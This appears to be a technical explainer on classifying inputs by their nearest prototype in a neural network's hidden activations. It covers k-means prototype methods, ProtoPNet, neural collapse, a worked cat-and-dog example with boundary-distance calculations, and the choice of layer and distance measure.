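# Classifying by nearest prototype in a neural network's hidden activations

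## Explaining a classifier's decision by similar examples

An image or text classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a bird species for a photograph, or "toxic" or "benign" for a comment. Many of the most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled training examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. A person cannot tell from those numbers why the network made a decision. Nearest-prototype classification is one of several methods that explain a decision by pointing to training examples that resemble the input. It stores a small set of representative points from the network's internal description of the training data, then gives a new input the class of the closest point.

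### Encoder, activations and head

A deep classifier has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns an input into a list of numbers, and the head turns that list into one score per class. The numbers in the list are activations, the outputs of the network's internal units for that input. Together they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In ResNet34, a common image network, the vector that reaches the head has 512 entries. Text models produce a vector for each word or word fragment, and *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) averages these into one vector per sentence.

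The head has a weight vector c_j for each class j. It computes the class's score, z · c_j, by multiplying each activation in the vector z by the matching weight and adding up the products. Most heads also add a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The encoder does the hard part, which is mapping sparrows and finches to different regions of the space, and the head only draws flat boundaries between those regions.

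People cannot easily read the head's weights as reasons. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a weight in a linear model means something to a person only if the number it multiplies does. Hidden units have no names, and there are many of them. The head of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet34, uses 2,048 activations for every class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested whether people could make sense of such a head. Their annotators saw visualisations of five activations that the head used for an unnamed class, along with the weights, and picked which of three images they thought the network scored highest for that class. They were right 35.6% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%. With a sparse head, which needs only 20 to 30 activations per class for the ImageNet photographs,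 they were right 63% of the time.

The number of weights is part of the problem, but listing only the heaviest weights of an ordinary head doesn't solve it. When Wong and colleagues restricted the head to its five most heavily weighted activations on a sentiment task, accuracy fell to 53%, about chance. Using all the other activations instead gave 91%.

The weight vectors are also poor examples of their classes. In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) prove that the head of a standard convolutional image network can formally be treated as a set of examples to compare against, with one weight vector per class. They then measured the cosine similarity between each weight vector and the activations of its own class, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. On three image datasets, the average was about 0.5, while the mean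 of a class's activations scored between 0.79 and 0.93. Training pushes the weight vectors to separate the classes, and they can do that even when they lie far from their own class's activations.

### Reasoning from cases

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes case-based reasoning as solving a new problem with the known solutions to similar past ones. An estate agent reasons this way when valuing a house at close to what similar houses nearby have sold for. A client who doubts the figure can go through the list of houses and object that one of them had a garden.

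The k-nearest-neighbour rule is the simplest mechanical way to classify by similar examples. It stores every training example with its label. For a new input, it measures the distance to each stored example, takes the k closest, and returns the most common label among them. With k = 1, it returns the label of the closest example.

Which examples count as similar depends on how distance is measured. Comparing raw pixels works badly, because two photographs of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. Comparing activations usually works better, because training has already moved members of a class closer together. If f is the encoder, the distance between inputs x and x′ is ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, the straight-line distance between their activation vectors. Rudin and colleagues note that this is mathematically the same as learning a custom distance for the original inputs.

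Comparing an input with every training example is slow, and the closest example may be atypical of its class. Prototypes address both problems. A prototype is a stored activation vector that represents part of a class, and the nearest-prototype rule gives an input the class of the prototype closest to its activations.

One way to get prototypes is to cluster each class's activation vectors with k-means. Someone chooses the number of centres, and the algorithm places them among the vectors. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The final centres are called centroids. For a bird species, one cluster might contain perched birds and another birds in flight, but k-means does not guarantee that a cluster matches anything a person would name. A centroid is an average, so it has no photograph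 of its own, and researchers show people the training examples closest to it. The alternative is to use the activations of real training examples as prototypes, so that each one comes with its own picture or text.

### How the idea developed

Researchers have used hidden activations to find explanatory cases since at least 1999. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) traces this history through a search of 1,102 papers, 34 of which described a network properly paired with a case-based explainer. In one of the earliest, Caruana and colleagues worked with a small network that predicted whether pneumonia patients would die. For each new patient, their method computed the distance between that patient's hidden activations and those of every training patient, then presented the closest as the explanatory case. They gave no detailed results and did not test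 the method with users.

A Korean group developed a similar method at about the same time, but searched for neighbours using the original input features, weighted by how much each mattered to the network. One of their weightings was the average change in the prediction, over the training data, when a feature was set to zero. A doctor or an engineer can check a comparison based on input features, though this advantage largely disappears when the features are pixels. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, instead used hidden activations and took neighbours from every layer.

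Other researchers built the comparison into the network itself. *Soft k-NN* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, shows why this is a small step. Each stored point x_n gets a weight proportional to exp(−β‖x_n − x‖²), where x is the point being classified. The weights are scaled to sum to one, and the prediction is the weighted average of the stored labels. As β grows, all the weight moves to the nearest point, and the formula becomes the nearest-neighbour rule. At any finite β the formula is smooth, so the usual training procedure for networks can adjust the stored points too.

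Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained such a network on handwritten digits. Its encoder compresses a 784-pixel image to 40 numbers, and a matching decoder can turn any 40 numbers back into an image. A prototype layer computes the squared distance from the encoded input to each of 15 learned prototypes, and a weighted sum of those distances gives the class scores. Training minimises four quantities at once:

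- the classification error;
- the error of the decoder's reconstructions;
- the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest encoded training image, which keeps the prototypes looking like digits;
- the average squared distance from each encoded training image to its nearest prototype, which makes the prototypes cover the data.

The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network of similar design.

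*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs, which are harder than digits. The paper's network, ProtoPNet, has no decoder and compares parts of images. For bird photographs, its encoder outputs a 7-by-7 grid with one activation vector for each region of the picture, and the network holds ten prototypes per species, each the size of one grid cell. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell, at distance d, and computes a similarity score log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so the score rises as d approaches zero. A weighted sum of these scores gives the class scores. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Training first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes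 together, drawing images towards prototypes of their own class and away from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that every prototype can be shown as part of a picture. The last step tunes the weights in the sum.

ProtoPNet has had many successors, but *This looks like what?*, a 2025 survey, still found a diverse set of open problems with these methods. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes, but when Boubekki and Clemmensen trained ProtoPNet on the same 200 bird species, it reached 66.4%, almost thirteen percentage points below the ordinary classifier in the same experiment. A more basic problem is that a network trained with prototypes is a different network from the one somebody already has and wants to understand, so what people learn from the first may not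 apply to the second.

For this reason, some recent work computes prototypes after training. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, introduced KMEx, which keeps the trained encoder and replaces the head with k-means prototypes. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, learn a shared set of part prototypes on a frozen encoder, one whose weights no longer change, and train a new head. They compare ten part-prototype designs, including their own, and only four leave the encoder unchanged. Freezing the encoder is also useful for studying the representation itself. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a study of gastrointestinal images, uses encoders without further training so that its analysis does not reflect changes made to suit a new head. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction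 Across Modalities* (2026) applies the simplest version, one centroid per class, to frozen vision, language and audio networks.

### Showing neighbours, or deciding by them

"Explanation by example" refers to two different practices. In the first, which Keane and Kenny call a "twin" system, the original network, including its head, makes the decision, and the explanation consists of training examples with similar activations. In the second, which they call a pipeline, the lookup of similar examples replaces the head and makes the decision.

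Showing nearest neighbours alongside an unchanged network's decision gives what Lipton calls a post-hoc explanation, which can be informative without revealing how the model works. In an example from Keane and Kenny, a network labels a handwritten 6 as a 0. The image's nearest neighbours are training images that look like sixes but are labelled 0, so a developer could start by checking the training labels.

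If two inputs have activation vectors z and z′ at the head, their scores for class j differ by (z − z′) · c_j, which is at most the distance between z and z′ times the length of c_j. Very close neighbours therefore get nearly equal scores. But distance weights every direction equally and the head does not, so an input can be close to a training example but on the other side of a decision boundary. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) offers a way to check for this by measuring how often the model gives the same prediction to inputs that share a nearest prototype.

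Dodge (2022), in *Position*, goes further, arguing that designers should not deploy case-based explanations unless the model really is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something similar. In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues had explained predictions of reoffending by citing people in the training data with identical features. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. That study used tables of personal records rather than hidden activations, and activations from the layer just before the head should do better for the reason above. The objection still stands in principle, because the original network does not use the displayed examples when it classifies an input. They support only the claim that the encoder places the input near them.

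When the lookup itself makes the prediction, the similar examples are part of how the decision was made. In the wrapper boxes of Su and colleagues, a transparent classifier such as nearest neighbours or k-means predicts the class from the network's activations, so "this input got this class because this prototype was closest" literally describes the last step. That description can still be incomplete. If a decision depends on n training examples, the explanation is fully faithful only when the user sees all n, and a centroid may average thousands.

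The explanation now applies to a new classifier. Su and colleagues state that their examples explain the wrapper, not the original network, and that the two can disagree on an input. Gautam and colleagues likewise describe the result of their conversion as another model, not a post-hoc explanation of the first, though Boubekki, a joint first author of that paper, later put "post-hoc" in the title of the 2026 paper on the same family of methods. Someone who deploys the lookup can therefore claim that its final step is transparent, given the activations. That claim does not extend to the original head, even if the lookup returns the same class every time, because the head computes its answer differently. In both cases, the encoder that produced the activations is as opaque as before.

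## Building the lookup from a trained network

KMEx, Gautam and colleagues' conversion method, starts from a trained classifier. It also needs the labelled training data and one new setting, the number of prototypes per class. In their experiments, the classifier was a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 10 to 30 epochs on the target dataset. The method should work with any encoder that outputs one vector per input.

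### The procedure

1. Run every training input x_i through the encoder f, and store the activation vector z_i = f(x_i) with the label y_i. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 512 activations per image come to about 31 million numbers. An ordinary computer can hold them in memory.
2. Cluster each class separately with k-means. For class k and L prototypes per class, k-means looks for the points p_k1, …, p_kL that minimise

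   J_k = Σ_{i: y_i = k} min_l ‖z_i − p_kl‖²

   Each training vector of the class adds its squared distance to whichever of the class's prototypes is nearest.
3. Discard the head.
4. Give a new input x the class of its nearest prototype:

   ŷ(x) = argmin_k min_l ‖f(x) − p_kl‖

The inner minimum is the distance to the closest prototype in each class, and argmin_k picks the class where that distance is smallest.
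5. To show a person what a prototype stands for, find the training images whose activations lie closest to it.

Gautam and colleagues used five prototypes per class on six datasets and twenty on a seventh, CelebA, a set of portraits labelled male or female. For the ten digits of MNIST, 50 vectors represent 60,000. The number of prototypes can differ between classes. Clustering takes little time compared with training. On MNIST, training the network and converting it took 346 seconds in total, while ProtoPNet took 3,597. For very large datasets, Gautam and colleagues suggest clustering a subset. Boubekki and Clemmensen call the scaling of k-means the main limitation of this family of methods, though their preliminary results on subsets look stable.

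Step 2 groups the training data by label, not by the head's predictions. If a photograph has the label "cat" but the head classifies it as a dog, its activations still contribute to a cat centroid. Because the procedure doesn't copy the head's decisions, the lookup can match the head only if the encoder already separates the classes well. This seems to be common, since the lookup's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all seven datasets.

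Step 5 relies on the centroids lying near real data. Gautam and colleagues argue that k-means makes this likely, because it places each centroid in the middle of a group of training vectors. The images closest to a centroid still only approximate it.

One prototype per class may not be enough, because a class's points don't always cluster around their mean. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) gives an example in which the means of two classes lie close together, both among the points of one class, so a point's distance to each mean is a poor indicator of its class. The tutorial's remedy is to run k-means within each class to get several prototypes.

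Christensen gives the same recipe for data of any kind in *Prototypes & NN*, a set of university lecture slides, but warns that the boundaries between classes may be poor because the algorithm places each class's prototypes without using examples from the other classes. The sum J_k for cats, for example, includes only cat examples. K-means puts prototypes where a class has many examples, and the boundary between two classes falls wherever the distances to their nearest prototypes are equal.

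One way round this is to train the encoder for the lookup. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the same clustering within classes and the same nearest-centroid rule, but alternates between clustering and adjusting the encoder so that inputs move closer to centroids of their own class than to any others. Because the encoder changes at every step, recomputing the centroids exactly would take a pass through the whole training set each time. The method uses running estimates instead, which slow training by about 5%. On ImageNet, the resulting networks were 0.24 to 0.32 percentage points more accurate than the same designs with ordinary heads. This is a good option for someone who has yet to train a classifier, but like ProtoPNet it produces a different network, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to understand an existing one.

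### A worked example

Suppose an encoder outputs only two activations per photograph, and the training set has four cats and four dogs:

- cats at (1, 3), (1, 5), (2, 0) and (2, 2);
- dogs at (5, 3), (5, 5), (6, 0) and (6, 2).

With two prototypes per class, k-means puts the first two cats in one group and the last two in another. The group averages, or centroids, are (1, 4) and (2, 1). Each cat lies 1 from its centroid, so J for the cats is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the lowest value possible with two prototypes. The dogs give (5, 4) and (6, 1) in the same way.

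The algorithm does not always find the lowest value of J. If it starts with centres at (1, 5) and (2, 2), the cats at (1, 3) and (2, 0) both join the second centre, which moves to about (1.67, 1.67). No cat then changes centre, so the algorithm stops with J at 5.33. People therefore usually run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J.

Now a new photograph arrives with activations (3, 2). Its distances to the four prototypes are:

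| Prototype | Class | Distance from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | cat | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 |
| (1, 4) | cat | √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 |
| (5, 4) | dog | √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 |
| (6, 1) | dog | √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 |

The nearest prototype is (2, 1), so the lookup returns "cat". It would illustrate that prototype with the "cat" training examples at (2, 0) and (2, 2), which are equally close to it.

### The distance to the class boundary

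The nearest dog prototype is twice as far away as the nearest cat prototype. A short calculation gives how much the activations would have to change before the answer became "dog", which cannot be determined from this ratio alone.

Write a for the nearest prototype, b for a rival prototype of another class, and D for the distance between them. The points equally far from a and b form a flat boundary at right angles to the line joining them. For a query q, consider the difference d_rival² − d_near² = ‖q − b‖² − ‖q − a‖². When the squares are multiplied out, the q · q terms cancel, so the difference changes at a constant rate as q moves in a straight line. If q moves a distance t in the direction from a to b, the difference falls by 2tD. It reaches zero, which is the boundary, when

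t = (d_rival² − d_near²) / (2D).

For the query (3, 2), with a = (2, 1) and b = (5, 4), the squared distances are 2 and 8, and D is √18, or 4.24. So t = (8 − 2) / (2 × 4.24) = 0.71, and the crossing point is (3.5, 2.5). For comparison, an input at the cat prototype (2, 1) would be 2 away from the nearest part of the boundary.

Having several prototypes per class requires two more checks. First, t must be calculated for every rival prototype, because the formula also divides by D and the closest rival may not give the closest boundary. Here the other dog prototype, (6, 1), gives (10 − 2) / (2 × 4) = 1, so 0.71 is still the smallest value. Second, another prototype of the query's own class may be closer than a at the crossing point, in which case the class does not change there. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, therefore treat the smallest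 t as a lower bound on the true distance, and as exact when no prototype of the query's class is closer than a at that point. It is exact in the example, because (3.5, 2.5) is 2.12 from both (2, 1) and (5, 4), and 2.92 from the other cat prototype.

They also compare it with an older and simpler bound, (d_rival − d_near) / 2, which needs only the two distances and never exceeds t. Factoring the difference of squares gives t = (d_rival − d_near)/2 × (d_rival + d_near)/D, and the last fraction is at least 1 because the path from a to b through q cannot be shorter than the straight line from a to b. For (5, 4) the two bounds are equal because the query lies on that line. For (6, 1) the simpler bound gives 0.87 and the formula gives 1.

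The distance of 0.71 from the boundary is specific to this lookup. With the same encoder but one prototype per class, at the class means (1.5, 2.5) and (5.5, 2.5), the same photograph would be 0.5 from the boundary.

The 0.71 is also a distance between activations, so it is only a weak guide to how much the photograph itself would have to change. Voráček and Hein can make guarantees about images of digits because their prototypes are also images, compared pixel by pixel. When an encoder first converts the image to activations, a guarantee needs a number s such that changing an image by some distance never moves its activations more than s times as far. The photograph would then have to change by at least 0.71/s. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, point out that finding the smallest such s is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and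 that practical methods may overestimate it greatly. An overestimate leaves the guarantee valid but may make it too small to be useful.

Their experiments also show how far a tiny change to an image can move its activations. They searched for the most harmful single-pixel change to 500 small colour photographs. In ordinary networks, this changed the predicted class of 33% to 52% of the images. Those networks classified images with a head, but a lookup on the same encoder would receive the same altered activations.

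### The head read as a set of prototypes

Boubekki and Clemmensen proved that the head of a standard convolutional network already uses one stored vector per class, so discarding the head is a smaller change than it may seem.

The encoder of such a network produces a grid of vectors h_1, …, h_R, one for each region of the image. An averaging step turns them into the single vector z that reaches the head. Leaving out any constant, the score of class j is z · c_j. The dot product of an average is the average of the dot products, so

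z · c_j = (1/R) Σ_r (h_r · c_j).

The right-hand side takes the dot product of each region with the vector c_j and averages the results. A prototype network also compares parts of the input with stored vectors and combines the results in a simple way. The head therefore fits the definition, with c_j as the only prototype of class j and the dot product as the similarity measure.

This is a proof about form. A dot product measures similarity only loosely, because doubling the length of an activation vector doubles all its scores, however far that takes it from c_j. Hess and colleagues get closer to a real nearest-prototype rule. They consider a softmax head, the usual kind, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Their proof has two steps:

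- Add one vector v to the weight vector of every class. For any input, this raises every class's score by the same amount, z · v, so the winner stays the same. Choose v so that the new vectors, c_j + v, all have equal length.
- Write the squared distance from z to a new vector as ‖z‖² − 2z · (c_j + v) + ‖c_j + v‖². The first and last terms are now the same for every class, so the class with the highest score is also the class with the nearest vector.

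Making C vectors equally long means solving C − 1 equations, so the theorem requires at least C − 1 activations. A ResNet34's 512 activations are enough for 200 bird species but not for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

A softmax head can be described as a nearest-centre rule, but its centres are poor examples of their classes. Multiplying every centre by ten would leave every decision unchanged, so the distance from an input to its centre has no fixed meaning. Hess and colleagues add that the centres may have negative entries, while the activations in many networks are never negative. In that case, no input can come close to its centre. They recommend using the mean activations of each class instead.

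The cosine similarities that Boubekki and Clemmensen measured support this. The table gives the averages for each kind of prototype, with the activations of its own class and with those of all others, on digits, photographs of animals and vehicles (STL-10) and bird species (CUB-200):

| Prototypes | Digits: own / others | STL-10: own / others | Birds: own / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's weight vectors | 0.48 / −0.05 | 0.46 / −0.04 | 0.51 / 0.00 |
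| One k-means centroid per class | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.47 |
| Five k-means centroids per class | 0.83 / 0.30 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.45 |
| ProtoPNet's prototypes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.97 |

An average cosine of about 0.5 corresponds to an angle of roughly 60 degrees between a weight vector and the class it scores. In a two-dimensional map of the activations of twenty sparrow species, the weight vectors were scattered and rarely near their own species, even after rescaling to the length of that species' activations. The k-means prototypes lay inside the clusters. Such maps distort distances, so the cosines are better evidence.

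The gap between the two columns matters more for telling classes apart than a high cosine alone. ProtoPNet's prototypes point in almost the same direction as their own class, but also in almost the same direction as everything else. Measured by the gap, the head does at least as well as k-means. The gap is 0.53 for both the head and five centroids on digits, 0.50 for both on STL-10, and 0.51 for the head and 0.42 for the centroids on birds.

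### Why a good head can have weights far from the data

The cat and dog example shows how this can happen. A head with weights (−1, 0) and constant 7 for cats, and weights (1, 0) and constant 0 for dogs, gives a photograph with activations (u, w) a score of 7 − u for cat and u for dog. The boundary is the line u = 3.5, and the head classifies all eight training photographs correctly, even though the cat weight vector (−1, 0) is more than 90 degrees away from every cat's activations.

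The nearest-mean rule, with one prototype per class at (1.5, 2.5) and (5.5, 2.5), has exactly the same boundary. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) shows that any such rule is itself a linear head. Expanding the squared distance to a class mean p gives

−‖z − p‖² = −z · z + 2p · z − p · p.

The term z · z is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest mean is equivalent to using a head with weights 2p and constant −p · p. In the example, the weights are (3, 5) for cats and (11, 5) for dogs. Unlike the first head's weights, these point towards the data, but both heads classify every input the same way. Multiplying all the first head's weights and constants by 4, then adding (7, 5) to both weight vectors and −36.5 to both constants, gives the second head.

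Ordinary training gives little reason to prefer the second head. Wang and colleagues note that the usual training objective depends only on the differences between class scores, which a shift shared by all classes does not change. So a low cosine does not mean that the head classifies very differently from the nearest-mean rule.

With more than one prototype per class, the lookup can produce boundaries that no linear head can, since a linear head can separate two classes only with a straight boundary. With the two prototypes per class from before, the boundary between cats and dogs runs down the line u = 3 to (3, 3), slants to (4, 2), and continues down the line u = 4. The lookup then classifies a photograph at (3.2, 5) as a dog, while both heads classify it as a cat. Adding prototypes allows more boundary shapes, but also more ways for the lookup's classifications to differ from those of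 the original network.

Boubekki and Clemmensen tried to get several prototypes per class by giving the head extra outputs and merging them into the original classes. Without further constraints on training, a single direction came to dominate each class.

### What long training does to the head

In some networks, the head and the nearest-mean rule converge on the same answers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and kept training them long after they classified nearly all the training images correctly. The activations of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from the average of all activations, spread out until they had equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the head's weight vectors lined up with them. The share of test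 images that the head and the nearest-mean rule classified differently fell towards zero.

They also prove that the last two effects follow from the first two. If each class has shrunk to a single point and the class means are evenly spread, the best linear head for those activations makes exactly the same decisions as the nearest-mean rule. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito, 2026) cites later studies that observed neural collapse with unequal class sizes as well.

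This seems to contradict the cosines of about 0.5, probably in part because Papyan and colleagues subtract the overall mean before comparing, while Boubekki and Clemmensen describe no such step. In the cat and dog example, the overall mean is (3.5, 2.5). Subtracting it gives class means of (−2, 0) and (2, 0), which point in the same directions as the first head's weights, (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Training length may also contribute. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, while Boubekki and Clemmensen followed the much shorter training of Gautam and colleagues. The activations in Boubekki and Clemmensen's networks had not shrunk to single points, since their cosines with the class mean would then have been 1.

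The further collapse has gone, the more closely one centroid per class should reproduce the head's decisions. But k-means can only find groups that still exist in the activations. If images of perched and flying birds of one species have nearly the same activations, five prototypes for that species will divide it along differences too small to mean much, and the pictures beside the prototypes may suggest distinctions that the encoder has almost erased.

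## Choosing the layer, the distance and the prototypes

Gautam and colleagues take activations from the layer just before the head, compare them by straight-line distance, and in most of their experiments store five k-means centroids per class. The layer, the distance and the prototypes can all be chosen differently.

How much the choice of layer, distance and prototypes matters depends mainly on the encoder. If the encoder has already been trained on the task, each class tends to form a tight group, and most sensible settings give nearly the same accuracy. With a general-purpose encoder not trained on the task, a poor setting can lower accuracy by ten points or more. Comparisons between settings should use labelled examples kept out of both the clustering and the final test, because choosing the best of many settings on the test data overstates the accuracy.

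### The layer

The usual choice is the last layer before the classification head, where the classes tend to be easiest to tell apart. By that point, many image networks have averaged the features from all regions of the image into one vector, so a lookup there can show which training images resemble the input but not which part of the input resembles them. Layers before the averaging keep this spatial detail.

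Earlier layers also separate the classes less well. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports the accuracy of a nearest-centroid lookup, with one centroid per class, at each layer of a network that classifies the rows of a table after reading some labelled rows. Averaged over 49 datasets, the lookup classified 73.5% of rows correctly before the first of the network's twelve main blocks, 80.4% after the fourth, 83.0% after the seventh and 85.4% after the last. The complete network reached 86.4%.

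Boubekki and Clemmensen tried to recover the spatial detail without giving up the later layers. They cluster patches of images instead of whole images, and can combine patches from several layers. Their ResNet34 has four blocks, and the version that uses the last three works like this:

1. Run an image through the encoder and keep the output of each of the three blocks. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, these are grids of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 cells, with 128, 256 and 512 activations per cell.
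2. Interpolate the grids to a shared size, so that every position in the picture has one vector from each block.
3. Divide each vector by its length and by its number of activations, then join the three into one vector of 896 numbers per position.
4. For each class, run k-means on the joined vectors from all positions in all its training images.
5. For a new image, find the nearest prototype at each position. Each position then casts one vote for the class of its prototype, and the class with the most votes wins.

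The result comes with a map that divides the photograph into segments, one for each prototype that won somewhere, and next to each segment a viewer sees the training patches closest to its prototype. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly, averaged over five runs:

| Classifier | Digits | STL-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
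| k-means on one vector per image | 99.4 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| Patch votes, last block | 99.4 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Patch votes, last three blocks | 98.5 | 77.9 | 52.8 |

Using patches from the last block barely lowers accuracy on digits and on STL-10, but lowers it by 3.9 points on birds. A likely reason is that every patch has an equal vote. In a photograph of a sparrow, only a few patches may show what distinguishes the species, and their votes can be outnumbered by those from patches of branch and sky.

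Adding two earlier blocks lowers accuracy on birds by another 22.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the "slight reduction" in the paper's abstract. Earlier blocks tend to respond to colours and textures that many species share, which may explain part of the loss. Step 3 may also contribute. Its formula gives vectors from the earliest of the three blocks a length of 1/128 and those from the last block a length of 1/512, so for the same angle between two vectors, the earliest block adds 16 times as much to the squared distance as the last. A weighting that favoured the last block might do better, so the 52.8% for this combination doesn't establish a limit on what several layers can achieve.

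Patch methods can mislabel examples too. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, each gut image has a single label, normal or abnormal, which the method copies to all 196 patches. Healthy tissue in an abnormal image therefore ends up among the examples of abnormal tissue, and the paper warns that the abnormal prototypes may represent the surroundings of a lesion. Similarly, a patch of sky in an image labelled "sparrow" is treated as an example of a sparrow.

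The gut study compares the last two of its encoder's twelve blocks. Its main classifier grades each patch's similarity to every prototype as low, medium or high, but the scores given here are for a simpler one, a nearest-neighbour vote among the prototypes. Each score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. With an encoder pretrained on gut images, it scored 0.96 at the second-to-last block and 0.98 at the last on one set of endoscopy images, and 0.80 and 0.79 on another. The pretraining data mattered more, as the scores on the first set fell to 0.87 and 0.84 with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. These results suggest that choosing exactly among the last few blocks is not worth much effort, though two neighbouring blocks can't show much about layers further back.

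Janusz and colleagues lose less accuracy with patches because they don't count every patch equally. Their method, ProtoQuant, compares each patch in the last block with a shared set of prototypes, keeps each prototype's best match in the image, and multiplies these matches by learned weights to get class scores. On ImageNet, with a frozen ResNet-50, it reached 77.86% accuracy, compared with 80.85% for the original network. With a frozen vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the gap was about half a percentage point.

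The drawback is that no single prototype decides the class. ProtoQuant classified birds with 87.76% accuracy when it could use all its prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten with the highest weights for each class, accuracy fell to 67.21%, so the decisions had depended on many small contributions, too many for a reader to go through. Further training after the cut brought accuracy back to 86.07%, which makes short explanations possible but means training another model.

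For a simple lookup, the last layer before the head is therefore the best starting point. Patches from the last block are worth trying if viewers need to see which parts of an image resemble a prototype. Using several layers may be more useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) stores class means at several layers for that purpose, not to choose a class.

### Straight-line distance or cosine

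Euclidean (straight-line) distance depends on both the direction and the length of the activation vectors, while cosine similarity depends only on their direction, so the two can assign an input to different classes. In the cat and dog example, the photograph at (3, 2) is closest to the cat prototype (2, 1) by Euclidean distance. But its cosine similarity is 0.992 with that prototype and 0.996 with the dog prototype (5, 4), so a lookup using cosine similarity would return "dog".

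Cosine does badly here because the dogs' vectors are mostly longer than the cats', and cosine ignores length. Cosine also depends on where the origin is. Subtracting the overall mean, (3.5, 2.5), from every vector moves the photograph to (−0.5, −0.5) and the cat prototype to (−1.5, −1.5). These point in the same direction, so the answer is "cat" again.

The two measures agree completely when all vectors have length 1. For two such vectors a and b,

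‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a · b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

so the vector at the smallest distance is also the one with the largest cosine. Centroids need one more step. The average of several unit-length vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, so the centroid must be rescaled to length 1 after averaging. If someone skips this, the two measures can still disagree.

In practice, Euclidean and cosine distance often give similar accuracy. In the tabular network, their accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at any layer and were equal after the last block. Image encoders may behave differently, but both measures have produced good results with them. Gautam and colleagues came close to the original networks' accuracy with Euclidean distance. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* takes the dot product of each input's activations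 with one unit-length centroid per class, which ranks the classes exactly as cosine does. With DINOv3 7B, a large image encoder trained without labels, this method classified 85.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

Rescaling can put small classes at a disadvantage, as *Teaching Students to Stand on Their Own* (2026) explains. Suppose that the activations have length 1 and that μ is the true mean of a class. The lookup only has m, the average of n training examples. The quirks of individual images do not fully cancel out in a small average, and what remains makes m longer:

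E‖m‖² = ‖μ‖² + (1 − ‖μ‖²)/n,

where E stands for the expected value. The expected product of a new member of the class with m is ‖μ‖², whatever n is. Rescaling divides this by the length of m, which is too large when n is small. If μ has length 0.7, an average of five images has a length of about 0.77, and the expected similarity comes out 9% too low. With 500 images, the loss is 0.1%. A new bird species with five photographs would therefore tend to lose close contests against species with hundreds. The paper's remedy is to estimate the loss for each class and lengthen its prototype to compensate.

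Euclidean distance without rescaling also has this problem. The quirks of individual examples that remain in the centroid add (1 − ‖μ‖²)/n to the expected squared distance between a new member and its own centroid, or about 0.1 in the five-image case. Here n is the number of examples in the cluster, so dividing a small class into many clusters makes the problem worse.

### Hubs

In high-dimensional spaces, some stored points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) found hubs with both Euclidean distance and cosine. These hubs tended to lie near the mean of the data.

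A short calculation shows why the mean matters. Take a stored point x and average its squared distance over all queries q, whose mean is μ. The result is

E‖q − x‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + E‖q − μ‖².

The last term is the same for every stored point, so points near the mean are closer to queries on average. In two dimensions this rarely determines which point is nearest, because a query at the edge of the data usually has other edge points right beside it. In hundreds of dimensions, a query may have no close neighbours. Its distances to the candidates are then all similar, and the small advantage of being near the mean can be enough to make a point the nearest.

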